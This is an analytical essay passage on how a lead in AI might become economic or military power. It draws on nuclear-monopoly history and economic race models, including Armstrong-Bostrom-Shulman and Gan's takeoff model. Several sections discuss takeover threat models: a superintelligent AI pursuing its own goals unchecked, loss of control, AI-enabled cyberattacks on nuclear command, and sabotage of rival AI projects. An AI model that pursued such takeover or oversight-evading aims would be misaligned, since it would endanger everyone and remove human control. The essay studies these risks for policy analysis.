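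We also can't calculate Anthropic's share of the total value from these accounts, because nobody has measured how much its customers gain. If a company pays $1,000 in AI fees for a program that would have cost $20,000 to write by hand, the company keeps 95 percent of the value. The steep fall in AI prices suggests that customers keep a large share of the benefit and that their share has grown.

### Using the technology instead of selling it

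Nearly all the inventors in these cases made their money from products or licences. Teece notes that know-how must be "sold or used in the market" to generate profits, and a developer of very capable AI would have unusually good opportunities to use its know-how itself. EMI could not have become a hospital chain just by owning a scanner, but an AI system that can do most mental work could write software, design drugs and trade shares for its developer.

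Suppose an hour of an AI system's work is worth $100 and costs $5 to run, and competition has pushed the rental price down to $8. The developer earns $3 an hour by renting the system out, and customers keep $92. If the developer could instead use the system itself and sell the result for $100, it would earn $95 an hour, more than it makes from 30 hours of rental.

This calculation no longer holds if rivals offer equally good AI for $8 an hour. Any firm can then rent their AI and do the same work, so competition pushes the price of the finished product down towards $8, and the developer is back to earning about $3. To earn much more from using a technology privately than from selling it, the developer needs a capability lead that lasts long enough to set up a business and find customers before anyone else sells a good substitute. Nordhaus's low average is likewise not simply a result of innovators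 choosing to sell. His data include manufacturers that invented better processes and used them in their own factories, and competition passed most of those savings on to customers too.

Complementary assets remain a problem. A developer whose AI designs a new drug still needs patients for trials, permission from regulators and a factory. But AI could supply many of the things EMI lacked, such as technical support and staff training. As AI learns to do more kinds of work, the remaining scarce assets will increasingly be physical goods, legal permissions and customers' trust.

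A developer can also profit by buying those assets before others realize what they will be worth. Teece suggests that an innovator might do this before announcing its invention. Jack Hirshleifer made the same point in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (1971), using the example of Eli Whitney, who earned little from his patent on the cotton gin but could have speculated on the price of cotton or of land suitable for growing it. An AI developer could buy land, power stations or shares in chip companies. Its long-term contracts for computing already work partly like this. If AI makes computing more valuable, the developer has secured it cheaply, but if prices fall, it still has to pay.

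The investment firm Renaissance Technologies shows the appeal and limits of using a technology privately. It has kept its mathematical trading methods secret for decades instead of selling them, and it eventually closed its main fund, Medallion, to almost everyone except its own employees. Gregory Zuckerman (2019), in *The Man Who Solved the Market*, calculates that Medallion earned about 66 percent a year before fees between 1988 and 2018, or more than $100 billion in total. But the firm has held the fund to around $10 billion by paying out its profits, because larger trades would move prices against it. A developer of general AI would face similar limits in any single market, but could spread its work across many.

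## How a technological lead turns into power over rivals

Unlike customers, who buy a new technology because they want it, rival countries don't want to be dominated, so a leader needs coercion to gain power over them. This requires a means of coercion that works, enough of it to matter, and a way to deliver it. The leader must also be willing to use it, or make its rivals believe it is, and the rivals must have no effective response.

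A leader can fail at any of these steps, as Germany did with its new weapons in the Second World War. Its Wasserfall anti-aircraft missile never got beyond testing. Its factories built about 1,400 Messerschmitt 262 jet fighters, but shortages of fuel and engines kept most of them on the ground. The V-2 missile was too fast to shoot down but too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Germany was the only country with nerve gas and made thousands of tons, but Hitler never used it, partly because an adviser wrongly told him that the Allies probably had it too. When German magnetic mines began sinking ships in 1939, the British recovered one intact and soon learned to demagnetise their ships' hulls.

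### Too few bombs and bombers

The United States built its atomic bomb partly because it feared a German one, and it was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 to August 1949. For most of that time it had very few. The warhead totals below come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*.

| Year | US warheads | The Soviet project |
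|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | Stalin orders a crash programme |
| 1946 | 9 | First experimental reactor starts |
| 1947 | 13 | Plants under construction |
| 1948 | 50 | First plutonium production reactor starts |
| 1949 | 170 | First test, on 29 August |
| 1951 | 438 | A handful of deliverable bombs |
| 1953 | 1,169 | Production in quantity begins |

Some other counts are higher (one gives 32 warheads for 1947 and 235 for 1949), but even these totals overstate what the air force could have used. In early 1947 the stockpile consisted of parts, and the teams who knew how to assemble them had gone back to civilian life. When President Harry Truman learned the state of the stockpile that year, he "looked grim and gray", according to a witness quoted in American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). Defeating the Soviet Union would have taken an estimated 400 bombs, which the United States did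 not have until 1951.

Delivery was just as difficult. At the start of 1948 the air force had 32 working bombers that could carry an atomic bomb, and six crews qualified for atomic missions. Up to a fifth of the target cities were too far away for the crews to fly back. In January 1949 General Curtis LeMay, the new head of Strategic Air Command, ordered a practice attack on an air base at Dayton, Ohio, at night and from the height crews would use in a war. The crews made 303 simulated attacks and missed by an average of almost two miles.

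American war planners expected Soviet forces to overrun most of Europe in about 45 days. The US Army had shrunk from 8.3 million people to under a million by mid-1947, so atomic bombs were the only quick way to strike back. A study that July assigned 34 bombs to 24 Soviet cities and assumed the United States had at least 100. The actual number, a closely guarded secret, was 13. Trojan, the war plan of January 1949, called for 133 bombs on 70 cities, and the stockpile did not reach that size until sometime that year. By then planners were working on a new version that needed up to 292.

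In a secret report of May 1949, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, Harmon, Rice and colleagues estimated what Trojan would achieve if every bomb reached its target. The attack would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industrial capacity and kill up to 2.7 million people, about a tenth of the population of the 70 target cities. It would not make the Soviet Union surrender, and would probably strengthen most people's will to fight. It also would not seriously impair the Soviet army's ability to advance into Western Europe, although fuel shortages would weaken the army later.

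These estimates seem plausible, since the Soviet Union had recently lost about ten times as many people in the war with Germany without surrendering. Harmon and his colleagues still wanted the United States to prepare for early use of the bomb, because nothing else could do serious damage so quickly. They thought the bomb would help the country win a long war, which is much less than the power to dictate terms.

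### The threats that Truman did not make

The United States also tried to trade its monopoly for an agreement. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan under which an international authority would control every dangerous stage of nuclear production and inspect every country. The United States would dispose of its bombs once the system was working, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Under Baruch's plan, it would have had to halt its own project and admit inspectors while the United States still had bombs, and the Americans would have kept their know-how even after giving up the bombs. That December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet participation.

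According to Perkins (1994), the philosopher Bertrand Russell hoped that the United States could use its atomic monopoly to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. Truman never made that threat, and the bomb's existence alone did not keep Stalin from blockading West Berlin in June 1948. Truman responded by sending B-29 bombers to Britain, but they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. An airlift of food and coal defeated the blockade. The bombers may have discouraged Stalin from shooting down the transport planes, but they did not make him reopen the roads.

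Some American officials wanted to attack before the Soviet Union could build up an arsenal. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes a December 1947 report by a board of scientists and officers who had evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini. The board urged the country to revise its idea of aggression so that its forces could strike first. The Joint Chiefs of Staff marked the relevant paragraphs for Truman's attention and left the decision to him. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, recommended a preventive war in an interview, and the air force removed him from his post.

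The argument for attacking the Soviet Union was that the American advantage would not last. Time's *Background For War* (1950) set out the case that American superiority would never again be as great, even if the United States kept making more bombs than the Soviet Union, because extra bombs add little once both sides have enough. George Quester's *Nuclear Monopoly* makes a similar case in retrospect, that a war with primitive atomic bombs might have prevented a later one with hydrogen bombs on both sides. This argument would be strong if the later war had been very likely. Truman opposed preventive war, writing, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." The later war has not happened, so his restraint looks right in hindsight, although luck may have had a lot to do with it.

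### How the Soviet Union ended the monopoly

Soviet physicists were working on nuclear chain reactions before the war, and calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium. The historian David Holloway, in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), describes how a spy sent Moscow a British report in October 1941 that said a bomb was feasible. Nobody acted on it. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trick. In early 1945 the Soviet project still had only about a thousand people. Stalin turned it into a crash programme after Hiroshima, and by 1951 it involved more than 600,000 people.

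About half of those people were looking for uranium or mining it. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American project, tried to keep uranium out of Soviet hands, and claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled about 90 percent of the world's uranium and thorium. But few people had ever searched hard for uranium. In 1946 the Soviet Union found large deposits in its zone of Germany. Soviet scientists had also found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, which reportedly saved them a year in building their first reactor.

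Soviet espionage continued throughout the Manhattan Project, and its full extent is still emerging. Historians identified a fourth spy, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019 (The Moscow Times, *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Project*, 2019). Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the first Soviet nuclear test, reports that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Without it, the American monopoly might have lasted five or six years instead of four.

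American leaders did not know how little time they had. Intelligence analysts gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. According to the CIA's account of the failure, a report repeated this forecast five days before the first Soviet test in 1949. Burr describes another paper that repeated it three weeks after the test, because its writers had not yet heard about it. A government that overestimates its lead by four years may reasonably decide to wait and so miss its chance to act.

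The next American lead was even shorter, at nine months. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon in August 1953, nine months after the first American hydrogen bomb test, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. The Soviet device was only about a twenty-fifth as powerful, so the American lead in capability was larger than the gap between the tests might suggest.

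### A longer or faster monopoly

The United States took about six years to build the 400 bombs its planners wanted, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb after four. If that test had come in mid-1953, as American analysts expected, the United States would have had about a thousand warheads and a much better bomber force when its monopoly ended. It could then have done far more damage than the 133 bombs in the Trojan war plan would have.

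We have some evidence of what the United States would have done with such an advantage, because it nearly had one. Burr notes that the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable nuclear weapons at the end of 1951 and did not make them in quantity until 1953. American forces were fighting Soviet-backed armies in Korea for most of that period, and Truman still did not use the bomb. A longer monopoly would probably have ended the American shortage of weapons, but not Truman's reluctance to use them. Soviet nuclear weapons affected policy long before there were many of them. Burr credits the first Soviet test with emboldening Stalin to approve the North Korean invasion.

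A faster build-up might have mattered more. With 400 bombs in 1946, the United States could have demanded, under threat of attack, that the Soviet Union stop its project and admit inspectors, while the Soviet Union was still three years from being able to test a bomb. Preserving a monopoly this way requires less force than conquering a country. But the United States would still have needed a president willing to carry out the threat, and it would have needed to know where the Soviet plants were, which American intelligence largely did not.

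### HMS *Dreadnought*

A leader can also lose part of its old advantage by introducing a better weapon. Britain's HMS *Dreadnought* made every older battleship obsolete in 1906. It had ten 12-inch guns where its predecessors had four, and its steam turbines drove it at 21 knots instead of about 18. Britain owned more of the obsolete ships than any other country. Sir Frederick Richards, a former head of the navy, complained that the government had in effect scrapped a fleet almost equal to all the others in the world combined.

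Suppose one navy has 40 old battleships and its rival has 20. If a new type of battleship makes all of them nearly worthless, the larger navy's lead, which took decades to build, shrinks to the few new ships it can finish before its rival starts building them. After that, relative strength depends on how fast each side's shipyards can build them.

Admiral John Fisher, who championed the *Dreadnought*, had a good answer to this objection. The United States and Japan were already planning battleships armed mainly with big guns, so the old fleet would soon have lost its value anyway, and Britain was better off going first. British yards built the *Dreadnought* in just over a year. Germany did not begin its first comparable ship until 1907, and had to widen the Kiel Canal so that such ships could pass between the Baltic and the North Sea. By August 1914 Britain had about 29 of the new ships and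 Germany had 17.

Britain kept its naval lead by outbuilding Germany, at great expense, and keeping the design secret contributed little. The lead let Britain confine most of the German fleet to port for most of the First World War and blockade the German coast. Britain still could not dictate to Germany, which had the strongest army in Europe and could respond at sea with submarines.

### When gaps of decades were decisive

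In the nineteenth century, a technological lead often turned into colonial conquest. In *The Tools of Empire* (1981), the historian Daniel Headrick estimated that Europeans and their descendants controlled 35 percent of the world's land in 1800 and 84 percent in 1914. At Omdurman in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army with machine guns, modern rifles and artillery killed at least 10,000 Sudanese in a morning and lost about 50 men. Most of the Sudanese weapons were many decades behind those of the Anglo-Egyptian army.

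Europeans had long had better guns than most African armies, but they rarely got far from the coast because malaria killed so many of them. Headrick argues that quinine, which protects against malaria, and steamboats that could travel up rivers did as much as guns to open the continent to Europeans. Herbert Kitchener, the British commander at Omdurman, had built a railway across the desert to supply his army. European states held about a tenth of Africa around 1880 and about nine-tenths by 1914.

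A conqueror could still lose to a rival that had acquired similar weapons. Emperor Menelik II of Ethiopia spent years buying modern rifles from European suppliers, including Italy. When an Italian army of about 17,000 attacked at Adwa in 1896, he destroyed it with a force of perhaps 100,000 men, many of them carrying such rifles. Ethiopia stayed independent for another forty years.

Earlier conquests in the Americas are harder to attribute to technology. Hernán Cortés took the Aztec capital in 1521 with about a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies, after smallpox had devastated the city. Daniel Kokotajlo rightly counts such cases as precedents for a takeover by a small group with modest technological advantages, but they also show how much such a group may depend on divisions among its opponents.

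### Ding on adoption

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries have risen by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as machine tools, electricity and computers, through their whole economies. He doubts that being first with a technology makes a country powerful. Spreading one takes decades and depends more on large numbers of ordinary engineers and technicians than on a few brilliant inventors.

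Before the First World War, Germany dominated the chemical industry and made nearly 90 percent of the world's synthetic dyes. Yet the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this to how widely American manufacturers adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts, and to American colleges that trained many mechanical engineers. In the 1980s Japan overtook the United States in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many people expected it to become the leading economy. It never did, and Ding argues that this was because American businesses in many industries made better use of computers.

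Ding disputes the assumption that a country with a working technology will go on to use it widely. A country that invents advanced AI may gain less from it than a rival that adopts it faster. He has found that China does much better on measures of innovation than of diffusion, so his theory does not imply that China will win. Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) likewise objects to comparisons with the atomic bomb, arguing that AI requires a long effort to get useful tools into classrooms, factories and armed forces.

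Ding's evidence comes from a few countries over long periods, and it concerns economic power. The atomic bomb increased the military power of the United States without spreading through the economy. Ding's theory also gives trained people a central role, but their supply would matter less if AI systems could do the engineering. The theory seems to be a good guide to AI that spreads through the economy as electricity did, but a poor one to AI that can design and operate new weapons within months.

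### AI as a decisive weapon

Nick Bostrom and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expect AI of the second kind. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that a project with a large enough lead could develop new technologies, hack its rivals' systems and outwit their leaders, so it might complete every step before anyone reacted. He also considered why the United States had not used its nuclear monopoly to take control of the world. He suggested that human organisations avoid large risks, struggle to coordinate and accept moral limits, and that a superintelligent AI acting on its own goals might not be held back in these ways.

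Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) compares a lead in AI with the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, which he estimates at 20 or 30 years. The coalition destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 in a ground war that lasted 100 hours. Like Kokotajlo, he argues that faster research could make a lead of a year or two just as decisive. But the coalition had spent about five months moving its forces into position, its factories had already built the weapons it used, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

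That last difference matters most in a contest between the United States and China. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) identifies two conditions for superintelligence to give its first developer a decisive military advantage. The improvement in military capability must be very sudden, since rivals could match or interrupt a gradual one, and it must make nuclear retaliation ineffective.

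The second condition is very hard to meet. If a country has 300 warheads it could retaliate with, and a surprise attack has a 99 percent chance of disabling each one, independently of the others, the chance of disabling all 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. Even at 99.9 percent per warhead, there is about a one in four chance that at least one survives. An attacker would do much better if it could disable them all at once through a shared weakness. In a passage excerpted by the Lowy Institute, Dan Wang describes a scenario in which a cyberattack cripples a rival's command and control. No one knows whether superintelligence could do this reliably, and the attacker could hardly test it in advance. Wang thinks that unless the advantage is decisive immediately, Chinese laboratories will probably follow closely, and the United States will lose its monopoly as it did with the bomb.

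### Sabotage before the lead matures

A rival that expects such an attack can act first. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025), argues that states would sabotage any rival that came close to dominating the world with AI, before it could use its lead against them. They might steal information, corrupt a training run with a cyberattack, cut off the power or bomb the data centre. The paper calls the resulting stalemate "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which neither side launches a nuclear attack because both would perish.

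States have sometimes attacked other countries' weapons programmes. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. None of the three countries had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and decided against it. Covert sabotage therefore seems more likely than bombing between the United States and China, and it may delay a rival by only weeks or months.

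The saboteur also has to know when to act. Satellites can easily spot a new data centre but not an improvement in software, and research feedback could make software improve very quickly on chips already installed. American analysts misjudged the date of the first Soviet bomb by four years, even though the project required reactors, mines and hundreds of thousands of workers. Governments that know their information is this poor might attack a project that posed no threat, or wait until one was too far ahead to stop.

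### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the prospect of an attack is a reason not to race. They grant the racers' assumptions that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments know this, and try to show that a race is self-defeating if both are true.

If the leader's success would threaten a rival state's survival, the rival has good reason to spy on the project or attack it. If spying works, the rival keeps pace and the leader gains little from racing. If spying fails, the rival has more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this danger. Rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then there would be nobody to race against. The leader might keep the project secret, but the data centres are probably too big to hide. Or rivals might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody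 could spare time for safety.

A leader that survives this stage may still lose control of its AI, because a decisive advantage would require very rapid progress, which leaves little time to develop methods of control. If the leader does keep control, the few people in charge of a system that can defeat foreign armies could also overpower their own government, so a democracy that won the race might not remain democratic.

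Governments may understand all this and still race. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control of it. The United States builds anyway because it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if it holds back, which it considers as bad as losing control. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5 percent would reverse the decision.

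For this reason, Katzke and Futerman model the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. The other two payoffs are the wrong way round in their table, but their description implies that a state racing alone gets 2 and a state holding back alone gets 0. If q is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when

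10q > 2q + (1 − q),

or when q is greater than 1/9. A government would need to be only 11 percent confident in its rival, so inspections could be far from perfect.

This result depends heavily on how bad it is to hold back alone. If holding back alone means subjugation, with a payoff of −100 instead of 0, the required confidence rises to about 93 percent. Katzke and Futerman could reply that a race between two states would itself be a catastrophe. If that outcome is worth −90 to each side, the figure falls to 56 percent. Their argument that restraint can be rational is sound, but they underestimate how much trust it would take, because the severe loss each side races to avoid is also what it would suffer if it held back and misjudged the other's intentions.

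### Whether deterrence would hold

A more pessimistic article from the Lowy Institute argues that deterrence would fail. Mutual assured destruction restrained the superpowers because neither could win a nuclear war. On this account, the first side to deploy AGI would gain an almost permanent monopoly and the other would face ruin, so each would rush to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before its rival could. The article calls this the "suicide region", because both governments know that the technology might destroy them but fear losing the race even more.

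The article and *Superintelligence Strategy* agree that a large AI lead would be decisive, but they disagree about how rivals would respond. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to deter both sides from building superintelligence, whereas the article predicts that each side will try to finish first. Which is more likely depends partly on whether sabotage is easier than building superintelligence. A follower three years behind has little hope of finishing first and a strong reason to interfere, while one a month behind may prefer to speed up.

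The article's conclusion also holds only if coming second is fatal. If the second country's nuclear forces could survive the first AGI, the leader could not destroy that country without risking its own cities, and the second country would have time to build its own AGI. For four years the Soviet Union had no nuclear deterrent, only an army that could overrun most of Europe, and its government survived. That precedent is reassuring only if the leader shares Truman's scruples, or if its AI works no faster than his bombers could.

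### Leads that do not transfer

In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, expects the United States and China to lead in different parts of the field, rather than one country leading overall. American firms have the best models and about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, compared with about 10 percent for Chinese firms. But China may do better at selling cheaper AI abroad and building it into robots, factories and vehicles. Kahl calls the likely result "asymmetric" bipolarity, in which neither country has a decisive advantage.

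In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five separate races, including those to innovate, to bring AI into national security organisations, to spread it through the economy and to shape the technology that other countries use. They object mainly to the assumption that invention leads to power, since a country can be ahead in one race and behind in another.

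Kahl's argument would weaken if one model could do the work in all these areas. An AI that designed better robots and reorganised factories would turn a lead in software into a lead in manufacturing, as Bostrom and Aschenbrenner expect. But someone would still have to build the robots. China installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, so even with the second-best AI, it might be the first to produce a new weapon in large numbers.

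## How the gap between winning and losing sets the pace of a race

A developer has to choose how fast to work before anyone knows who will win, so its pace depends on the payoffs it expects. Economists worked out the basic relationship in the 1970s and 1980s for firms racing to patent an invention. Later researchers modeled races with a danger that all racers share, such as losing control of an AI system, to study when rivals would choose to slow down.

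### Beating the rival and arriving sooner

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modelled firms that pay for a chance of making a discovery, with the whole prize going to the first. Suppose that two developers succeed at constant rates of h₁ and h₂ per year. When one of them succeeds, the winner gets V and the loser gets L (Loury's losers get nothing). Both discount the future at a rate of r per year, so a payoff is worth less the longer it takes to arrive. Before research costs, the first developer's expected payoff is

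(h₁V + h₂L) / (h₁ + h₂ + r).

If the developer raises h₁ a little, its payoff rises, per unit of extra speed, by

[(V − L)h₂ + rV] / (h₁ + h₂ + r)².

The term (V − L)h₂ is the gain from beating the rival. Extra speed sometimes turns a loss into a win, which is worth the prize spread, V − L, and does so more often against a fast rival. The term rV is the gain from having the technology sooner, which would matter even to a developer with no rivals.

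Suppose each developer would need five years on average, so h₁ and h₂ are both 0.2. Let r be 5 percent and V be 100. The table shows how much the first developer gains by raising h₁ from 0.20 to 0.21.

| Loser's payoff, L | From beating the rival | From arriving sooner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −200 | 2.90 | 0.24 | 3.14 |
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.24 | 1.21 |
| 80 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

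When losing is worth as much to a developer as winning (L = V), its only reason to hurry is impatience. A government that expects subjugation if it loses (L = −200) would give up about 13 times as much for the same extra speed.

A race can also be slower than is best for the developers. If they planned jointly, they would care only about how soon they receive V + L between them, not who wins, so extra speed would be worth r(V + L)/(h₁ + h₂ + r)² to the pair. With the numbers above, a developer acting alone gains more than this from extra speed when L is below 80, so it goes too fast. When L is above 80, it gains less and goes too slowly, because it would rather leave the work to the other.

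The effect of adding rivals depends on how the developers pay. In Loury's model, firms commit their whole research budget at the start. With more rivals, each firm is less likely to win and commits less, although the discovery still tends to come sooner because more firms are trying. *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) instead has firms pay as they go and stop when one wins. Each firm then works faster when it has more rivals, partly because it will probably have to pay for less time. AI developers do both, since they sign contracts for chips years ahead but can change their experiments from month to month.

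### How much of the prize the racers spend

Some spending brings a technology forward, and some only changes who gets the prize. Economists often model pure rivalry as a lottery contest, a set-up that Gordon Tullock made popular in 1980. Each contestant's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, as in a raffle. If one contestant spends x and all n of them together spend X, its expected payoff is

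L + (V − L)x/X − x.

More spending stops being worthwhile when (V − L)(X − x)/X² equals 1. If all the contestants are alike, x is X/n, and total spending is

X = (V − L)(n − 1)/n.

When the loser gets nothing (L = 0), two rivals together spend half of the prize V, and five rivals together spend 80 percent of it. With a prize of 100, each of two rivals comes out 25 ahead on average, and each of five only 4 ahead. If the winner still gets 100 but the loser gets 80, two rivals spend a total of just 10, and each comes out 85 ahead on average. The raffle model fits spending on poaching a rival's staff better than spending on experiments, because experiments produce some knowledge whoever wins.

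### When the follower gives up

No firm is ever ahead in Loury's race, because past research doesn't affect any firm's future chance of success. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) drops that assumption. In its simplest model, a firm's chance of success grows with the time it has spent on research, and the prize is large enough to cover one firm's research but not two firms'. The firm that starts later then gives up immediately, even if it is only a day behind, because it can foresee that the leader will be first to reach the point where continuing is profitable whatever the rival does. After that, the leader won't quit and the follower would lose money by staying.

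A follower competes if it has some hope of taking the lead. It might have a lucky early breakthrough or catch up before the leader notices. In another of their models, a firm can advance one step in each period, or two steps at more than twice the cost, and it sees its rival's move only afterwards. If both firms finish in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, and if they tie, they split the prize evenly. Suppose the prize is 100, one step costs 5, two steps cost 20, and the leader is one step from the finish.

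| Follower's position | What the firms do | Leader's expected profit | Follower's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level with the leader | Both take two steps | 30 | 30 |
| One step behind | Leader takes two steps 60% of the time; follower quits 70% of the time and otherwise takes two | 80 | 0 |
| Two or more steps behind | Follower quits; leader takes one step | 95 | 0 |

Firms therefore spend more when the race is close. The two firms keep 60 of the 100 between them when they are level, and 95 when one is far ahead. Christopher Harris and John Vickers (1987) found a similar pattern in *Racing with Uncertainty*, which models races where progress is partly random. The leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap narrows.

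The leading AI laboratories have overtaken one another every few months, so these models predict that they will race hard. A government that fears its rival's victory is also less likely than a firm to quit, because it receives the loser's payoff, L, whether it drops out or finishes second. A very negative L can therefore justify spending a lot on a small chance of winning.

### Cutting safety to win

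A developer can also go faster by being less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 after a disaster. The paper calls e "enmity", but it is the prize spread. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

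Suppose first that the teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. A team that lowers s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance when

s = μ/(en),

unless this is above 1, in which case every team takes full precautions. With two teams and μ at 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent when e is 1 and zero when e is 0.5. With five teams, the figures are 80 and 60 percent.

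Surprisingly, the danger can rise when teams learn more. The next table gives the chance of disaster for two teams when μ is 2.

| What the teams know | e = 1 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 19% | 12% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% | 10% |

A small cut in safety probably won't change who wins when teams know nothing, but it can decide the race when they learn that they are nearly level. The leader's safety level then falls to Δ/e, where Δ is its lead in capability. Learning that the lead is large can't make up for this, because the uninformed teams were already taking full precautions. If e is small, though, even a short lead lets the leader feel secure, so full knowledge is slightly safer than partial knowledge in the last column.

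Sharing the prize reduces e directly. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by every firm to donate part of any enormous profit to good causes. Suppose that, in the case above where e is 1 and everyone's capability is public, the winner gives away half its prize and firms consider a donation 40 percent as bad as a disaster. The effective value of e falls to 0.625, and the chance of disaster falls from 42 to 28 percent. Each firm's expected payoff rises from 0.29 to 0.40 because a disaster is less likely and losing is less painful. The firms still have to trust the winner to pay, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that it might by then be powerful enough to refuse.

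Profits earned along the way can also make developers more careful. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates developers who copy whichever strategy has earned the most. They earn a little in each round and a large prize at the end, and skipping safety makes them 1.5 times as fast but may cause a setback that wipes out their gains. If the final prize is much larger than the earnings along the way, reckless developers take over unless the risk of a setback is above about 78 percent, although the group would do better to play safe at any risk above 33 percent. If the final prize is very distant, safe developers take over even at a risk of 60 percent. AI companies already earn large revenues, so they have more to lose from a setback than they would if AGI were the only prize.

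### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan tries to quantify how much competition speeds up AI. The model covers a takeoff from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories each choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Devoting more gets a laboratory to the end of the takeoff sooner but leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all three stand to gain.

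The laboratories also compete for a commercial prize. Each month of head start raises a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 8 percent, so a full year multiplies them by 2.5. The contest is far from strictly winner-take-all, because a laboratory with a year's lead over two evenly matched rivals wins the prize 55 percent of the time.

A racing laboratory accepts another month's delay only if the delay reduces the total danger by at least

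Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start helps, and π is the prize's share of everything that the laboratories stand to gain. Gan sets these at 3, 0.25 percent, 0.075 and 0.5. The required reduction is then 0.75 percentage points plus 7.5, or about 8.3. (Danger here means the monthly risks added together, which is not quite the same as the probability of a catastrophe.) If one rule set the same research share for everybody, delay would not change who wins and the laboratories would count all of the danger, so they would accept another month for a reduction of only 0.25 points.

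| Case | Length of takeoff | Computing spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing laboratories | 28 months | 11% | 53% |
| Three racing laboratories | 18 months | 50% | 75% |
| Four or five racing laboratories | 15 months | 95%, the maximum | 81% |
| Three, with a prize that ignores speed | 55 months | 0.33% | 12% |
| Three under a common rule | 69 months | 0.06% | 6% |

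Making the prize independent of speed lowers the chance of catastrophe by 63 points, which is 91 percent of the reduction a common rule achieves. But this share depends on the order in which Gan removes the causes of the race, because each laboratory also ignores the harm its speed does to the other two laboratories. If Gan first makes each laboratory count that harm in full, the chance of catastrophe falls to 33 percent, and the contest accounts for only 39 percent of the total reduction. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A laboratory that counts only a third of the danger gives the prize three times as much weight relative to the danger. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the reduction.

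One laboratory can't achieve much by slowing down alone. If it cuts its research to the level a common rule would set, the other two slow only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57 percent.

In the model, publishing every finding immediately would be as effective as a common rule. No laboratory could get ahead, so none would gain by hurrying, and each would face all the danger that its own research adds to the shared technology. This would remove the term for beating the rival from the patent-race formula. In practice, publication would be less effective, because laboratories would withhold some findings or release them late. Foreign rivals could also read the published findings, which might turn a race between companies into a closer race between countries.

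### What went into Gan's estimate

Gan calculated the 69 months but assumed the 18 months. Gan took the length of the takeoff, the 75 percent chance of catastrophe and the number of companies from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing on capability research, and then chose the value of κ that would make them do so. The calculation therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain a race at that speed, but it isn't evidence that the contest is that strong.

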